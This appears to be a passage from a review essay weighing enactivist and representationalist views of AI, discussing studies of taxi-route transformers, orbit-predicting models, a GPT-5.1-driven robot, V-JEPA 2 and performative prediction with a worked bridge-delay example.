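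As a check, Xie and colleagues scored three of the two-armed models against recordings from a one-armed robot. The correlation with success fell from 0.999 to 0.246. An enactivist would expect this, because a representation that suits one body may not suit another. But three models would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, so the comparison is only suggestive. The exact body seems to matter less, since for the 12 vision-language-action models, recordings from two different single arms gave almost the same correlation with success on one of those arms.

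The measurement is also less useful when a lot of learning follows it. Xie and colleagues scored 14 vision networks that other researchers had frozen and used as the first stage of robot policies. The correlation between score and success was 0.68 when the policies learned from very few demonstrations, and 0.24 when they learned from the largest number. There was no positive correlation when the policies learned from task rewards through reinforcement learning, though success varied too much between runs for those experiments to be a fair test.

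Both sides can claim some support from this study. The scores predict success to some extent without any model having to act, which favours studying representations alone. But calculating the scores requires a record of movement as well as the model's internal states, and a model scores higher when it groups situations by what a robot does in them.

### Legal turns and coherent maps

The transformers trained on taxi directions did very well on conventional tests but failed when routes included detours. Vafa and colleagues use a game to explain why a test of single moves can mislead. The game has seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and a player may drop a disc into any column that is not full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it does not track the board.

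They therefore tested longer continuations in two ways, counting a continuation as accepted if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. A model fails if it accepts a continuation after one route but not after the other. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different intersections, and some continuations are legal only from the first. The model has to accept such a continuation after the first route and reject it after the second.

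All the trained transformers chose a legal next turn almost every time. The one trained on random walks found essentially all the continuations that distinguish two intersections, but scored only 0.50 out of 1 on compression. The one trained on shortest paths scored 0.20 on finding those continuations and 0.10 on compression. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid. The share of valid routes fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and to 6% when they replaced 10%.

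Beckmann and colleagues argue that a low compression score does not necessarily mean that a model's map is incoherent. They examined 146 pairs of routes in the random-walk model, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. They could read the correct intersection from the model's activations after both routes in every pair, even though 94 pairs failed the compression test. The model lost track of its position later, during the continuations. When they moved the destination further away and kept the routes the same, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

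Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, and success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation that the model loses its position, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed, so that is probably not the whole problem.

They also compared several models by the share of intersections they could identify from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. The last model in the table comes from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) and learns to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state.

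| Training routes and model | Intersections identified reliably | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, 1,600 dimensions | 99.6% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, 384 dimensions | 99.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, 384 dimensions, next-state prediction | 99.9% | 78.5% |

This internal measurement separates the models whose performance collapses from those whose performance mostly holds up, and does so much better than the average accuracy of Vafa and colleagues' probe, which was 91% for shortest paths and 99% for random walks. But it barely distinguishes the larger random-walk model from the smaller ones, although their success rates differ by about 15 percentage points. Beckmann and colleagues attribute that gap to how often each model loses track of its position rather than to the quality of its map.

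The feedback loop helps explain why a good map is not enough, because the model's own turns can take it into situations that were rare in training. Training rides started 9 moves from their destination, but in one of the tests the typical distance was 32, and the model had learned to wander. As a result, 5.4% of the states in that test were at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go, compared with only 0.1% in data like the training data. In those states, the signal for the current intersection weakened sharply. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* avoids part of this problem by choosing test trips that require planning no further ahead than the training rides did.

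A defender of internal measurement can point out that researchers could have measured the weak signal in advance by feeding long, wandering rides to the frozen model. But they would first have had to know that the model's own choices would lead to such rides.

### Orbits without forces

A model can also predict well in its usual task but fail to transfer what it has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's laws, under which a planet's path depends on the force of gravity.

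Their test examines how a model extrapolates from a small amount of data about a new task. In the board game Othello, different orders of play can lead to the same position. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, train the model on a few labelled games, and repeat this with many different labellings. If the model generalises according to position, it should always give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and often give different labels to games that reach different positions.

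The orbit model was trained further to output the force on a planet at each point. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between parts of the data. The Othello models tended to treat board positions alike if the same next moves were legal in each.

The orbit model's failure is odd because its accurate predictions already contain most of what is needed to calculate the force. Suppose a planet's position along one axis is 0, then 10, and the model correctly predicts 18. The planet moved 10 units and then 8, so its acceleration is −2 units per step squared. Multiplying by its mass gives the force. An observer could do this calculation from the model's outputs, much as Richens and colleagues' method extracts transition probabilities from an agent's choices. The model did not learn to do it from a small number of examples, so information that an observer can extract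 does not always help the model with a new task.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated internal code for each one, so it had to learn from data which bins are close in space. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the codes with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. In simpler experiments with waves, doubling the number of bins multiplied the unexplained part of the coordinates by about 2.5, and doubling the data divided it by about 2.2.

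Liu and colleagues gave the model continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs to teach it to cope with its own small errors. The model then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. To get something closer to Newton's approach, they restricted the model to the most recent positions. Over a short enough interval, the current and previous positions determine the next one, and calculating it involves the force. With a long history, the model could simply continue the ellipse. They report that representations of force appeared when they shortened the history.

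None of these models acted on anything, so a lack of interaction cannot explain why one represented forces and another did not. The difference came from an assumption about space and time that researchers supplied, as Locatello and colleagues' theorem would suggest. But finding forces inside a model does not show that the model can use them in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

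Beckmann and colleagues also interpret grouping by legal moves more favourably. In the random-walk taxi model, 91% of intersections have representations closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. If the model confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal, and the record of its recent positions often lets it recover. An enactivist could welcome a geometry organised by what the taxi can do next, though in this model it exists alongside an accurate map.

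### One model in two loops

Most comparisons so far have been between different models, but one model can also behave differently when only the loop around it changes. In one version of the detour test, Vafa and colleagues gave each of the random-walk model's turns a 75% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, and 74% of the sampled trips were valid. When the replacement was instead the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, only 51% were valid.

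A language model acts in an interactive environment through a harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. The harness can also manage the model's context, which is the input the model receives at each step.

Context management affects how much of the history reaches the model, so the same weights can produce different policies. Suppose an agent finds on its fifth move that a blue switch opens a door, and needs this fact two hundred moves later. It can go straight to the switch if the harness has kept the early moves or a good summary of them, but otherwise it has to discover the switch again.

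If the same model were used with two harnesses, measuring its weights alone would give the same result for both, even if the agent did much better with one. Measurements of its activations could differ, because the model receives different inputs, but a researcher would need to know which harness to use when recording them. A large change in the model's score between harnesses would be good evidence that its behaviour depends on the loop around it.

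Such a change would be weaker evidence for the enactive account, because it would not show that the model acquired its abilities by acting, or that its internal structure would have no meaning without an environment. A representationalist could also count the harness as part of the system, since it serves as a memory, and the difference would then be internal to the system.

### Putting a pretrained model in a robot

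If acting were necessary for a useful representation of the physical world, models that learned mostly from pictures and text should do badly at reasoning about a body. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 8,972 questions about recordings of a simulated robot doing household tasks. In the forward task, a model sees the first image and a list of actions, and puts the later images in order. In the inverse task, it sees the images in order and arranges the actions. The table gives the percentage of neighbouring steps in the right order for people and for GPT-5, one of the two strongest of the 30 models tested.

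| Images in the sequence | GPT-5, forward | People, forward | GPT-5, inverse | People, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.6 | 93.6 | 86.3 | 92.1 |
| 6 | 64.2 | 93.9 | 68.8 | 94.3 |
| 10 | 46.9 | 95.1 | 55.3 | 96.3 |

Some of the model's decline comes from the format. With three images there are only two possible orders, and with ten there are 362,880, so guessing helps much less. But people had the same disadvantage and did not get worse, so the gap between them and the model is real. Wang and colleagues tested only models available in 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

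The errors also reflect features of human bodies. GPT-5 mini did significantly worse when the researchers widened the camera's view far beyond the usual human range. Raising the camera half a metre above eye level lowered its accuracy on the forward task by 13 percentage points. It mistook the robot's left hand for its right about twice as often as the reverse. Changing the robot's colour made no significant difference. A likely explanation is that the model learned from pictures that people took from their own height, mostly of right-handed people. Passive data can therefore reflect the perspective of the people who were acting when it was recorded.

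ENACT tests reasoning about interaction, but a model's answers never change what it sees next. In *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026), the model's choices did change what it saw, because GPT-5.1 drove a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. At each step the model received a new image, along with all the earlier images and its own written reasoning, and chose to move forward, reverse or turn. Its task was to find a toy penguin and touch it.

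The robot succeeded in four of five attempts and got stuck against a table leg in the other. In a harder task, knocking over the toy penguin, it succeeded twice, failed to topple the penguin once, and failed to find it twice. In one run, the robot drove forward 60 cm and lost sight of the penguin. The model inferred that the penguin must now be to its left, and the robot turned left and found it. Later in the same run, the robot lost sight of the penguin again and drove towards a different one in the distance.

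Spinelli and Martins argue that these results challenge the view that intelligence of this kind requires a body. The results count against a strong version of that view, but the study is small, tests only one model and doesn't compare it with a baseline, such as a simple program that turns until it detects a penguin. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify the claim that GPT-5.1 had no experience of embodiment in training. The model also needed the robot's software to keep sending it earlier images to work out where the penguin had gone.

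Together, the two studies suggest that an offline test can underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. In ENACT, the model has to order a whole sequence at once, whereas the robot could manage with rough predictions because it got a new picture after every move. It often drove forward before it was properly lined up, then corrected its course and spiralled in on the penguin. This is close to Brooks's advice to consult the world. The taxi transformer got no such feedback, since its only new inputs were its own turns.

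V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, shows that a network trained passively on video may need little action data to control a robot. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. They then froze it and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network to predict how the first network's internal states change when a robot arm moves. The system searches for movements whose predicted result is closest to its internal state for a picture of the goal. It picked up and placed objects with arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data.

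That is about one hour of robot recordings for every 16,000 hours of video. Training was divided much as in Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' experiment, in which one network learned from still images and another learned the effects of actions. Here too, the learner did not have to choose the actions it learned from. But the system was sensitive to the camera's position, because it had to infer the arm's directions of movement from the camera's view. The researchers tried several positions before finding one that worked well.

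### When a prediction changes what it predicts

A robot that reaches for a cup does not usually change how cups behave. People, by contrast, often react to a model's predictions, and the reaction can make those predictions wrong. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give this problem a general form in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable settings, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people use the model with those settings. The model's average loss in use is

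PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

The settings appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A setting θₛ is performatively stable if no other setting has a lower average loss on the data that θₛ produces. Retraining on those data would then not change the model.

Suppose an app predicts the delay on a bridge with a single number, θ minutes. When it predicts a long delay, some drivers go another way, so the average delay is

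30 − 0.5θ

Before anyone uses the app, the average delay is 30 minutes, so the app learns to predict 30, which is the best prediction on the stored data. Once drivers see that prediction, the average delay falls to 15. Retrained on the new data, the app predicts 15, and the delay rises to 22.5. The next predictions are 22.5, 18.75 and about 20.6, and they settle at 20, where the prediction equals the delay it produces (30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20).

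Repeated retraining can also move predictions away from the stable point. If drivers react more strongly, so that the average delay is 50 − 1.5θ, the stable point is still 20, but an app that starts by predicting 22 minutes will next predict 17, then 24.5, then 13.25, getting further away each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For squared error in this example, the condition is that adding a minute to the prediction changes the average delay by less than a minute.

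A stable prediction is not necessarily the best one either. Suppose that, with the milder drivers, longer predictions also make delays more variable, with a variance of 9θ. At the stable prediction of 20 minutes, the average squared error is 180, all of it from the variance. If the app predicts 18, the average delay is 21, so the prediction is 3 minutes too low. But the variance falls to 162, and the average squared error is 162 + 9 = 171, the lowest possible. Retraining would not settle on 18, because it always moves the prediction towards the average delay in the latest data.

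Nobody could work out any of this by inspecting the app, because its whole internal state is one number, which doesn't show how drivers respond. Someone who knew the formula for that response could calculate every later prediction without running the app. Stored data from one version are not enough, however. Suppose the app has settled at 20 and its developers use the latest records to evaluate a version that predicts 18. The average delay in those records is 20, so the new version appears to be 2 minutes too low, but it will be 3 minutes too low once drivers start using it.
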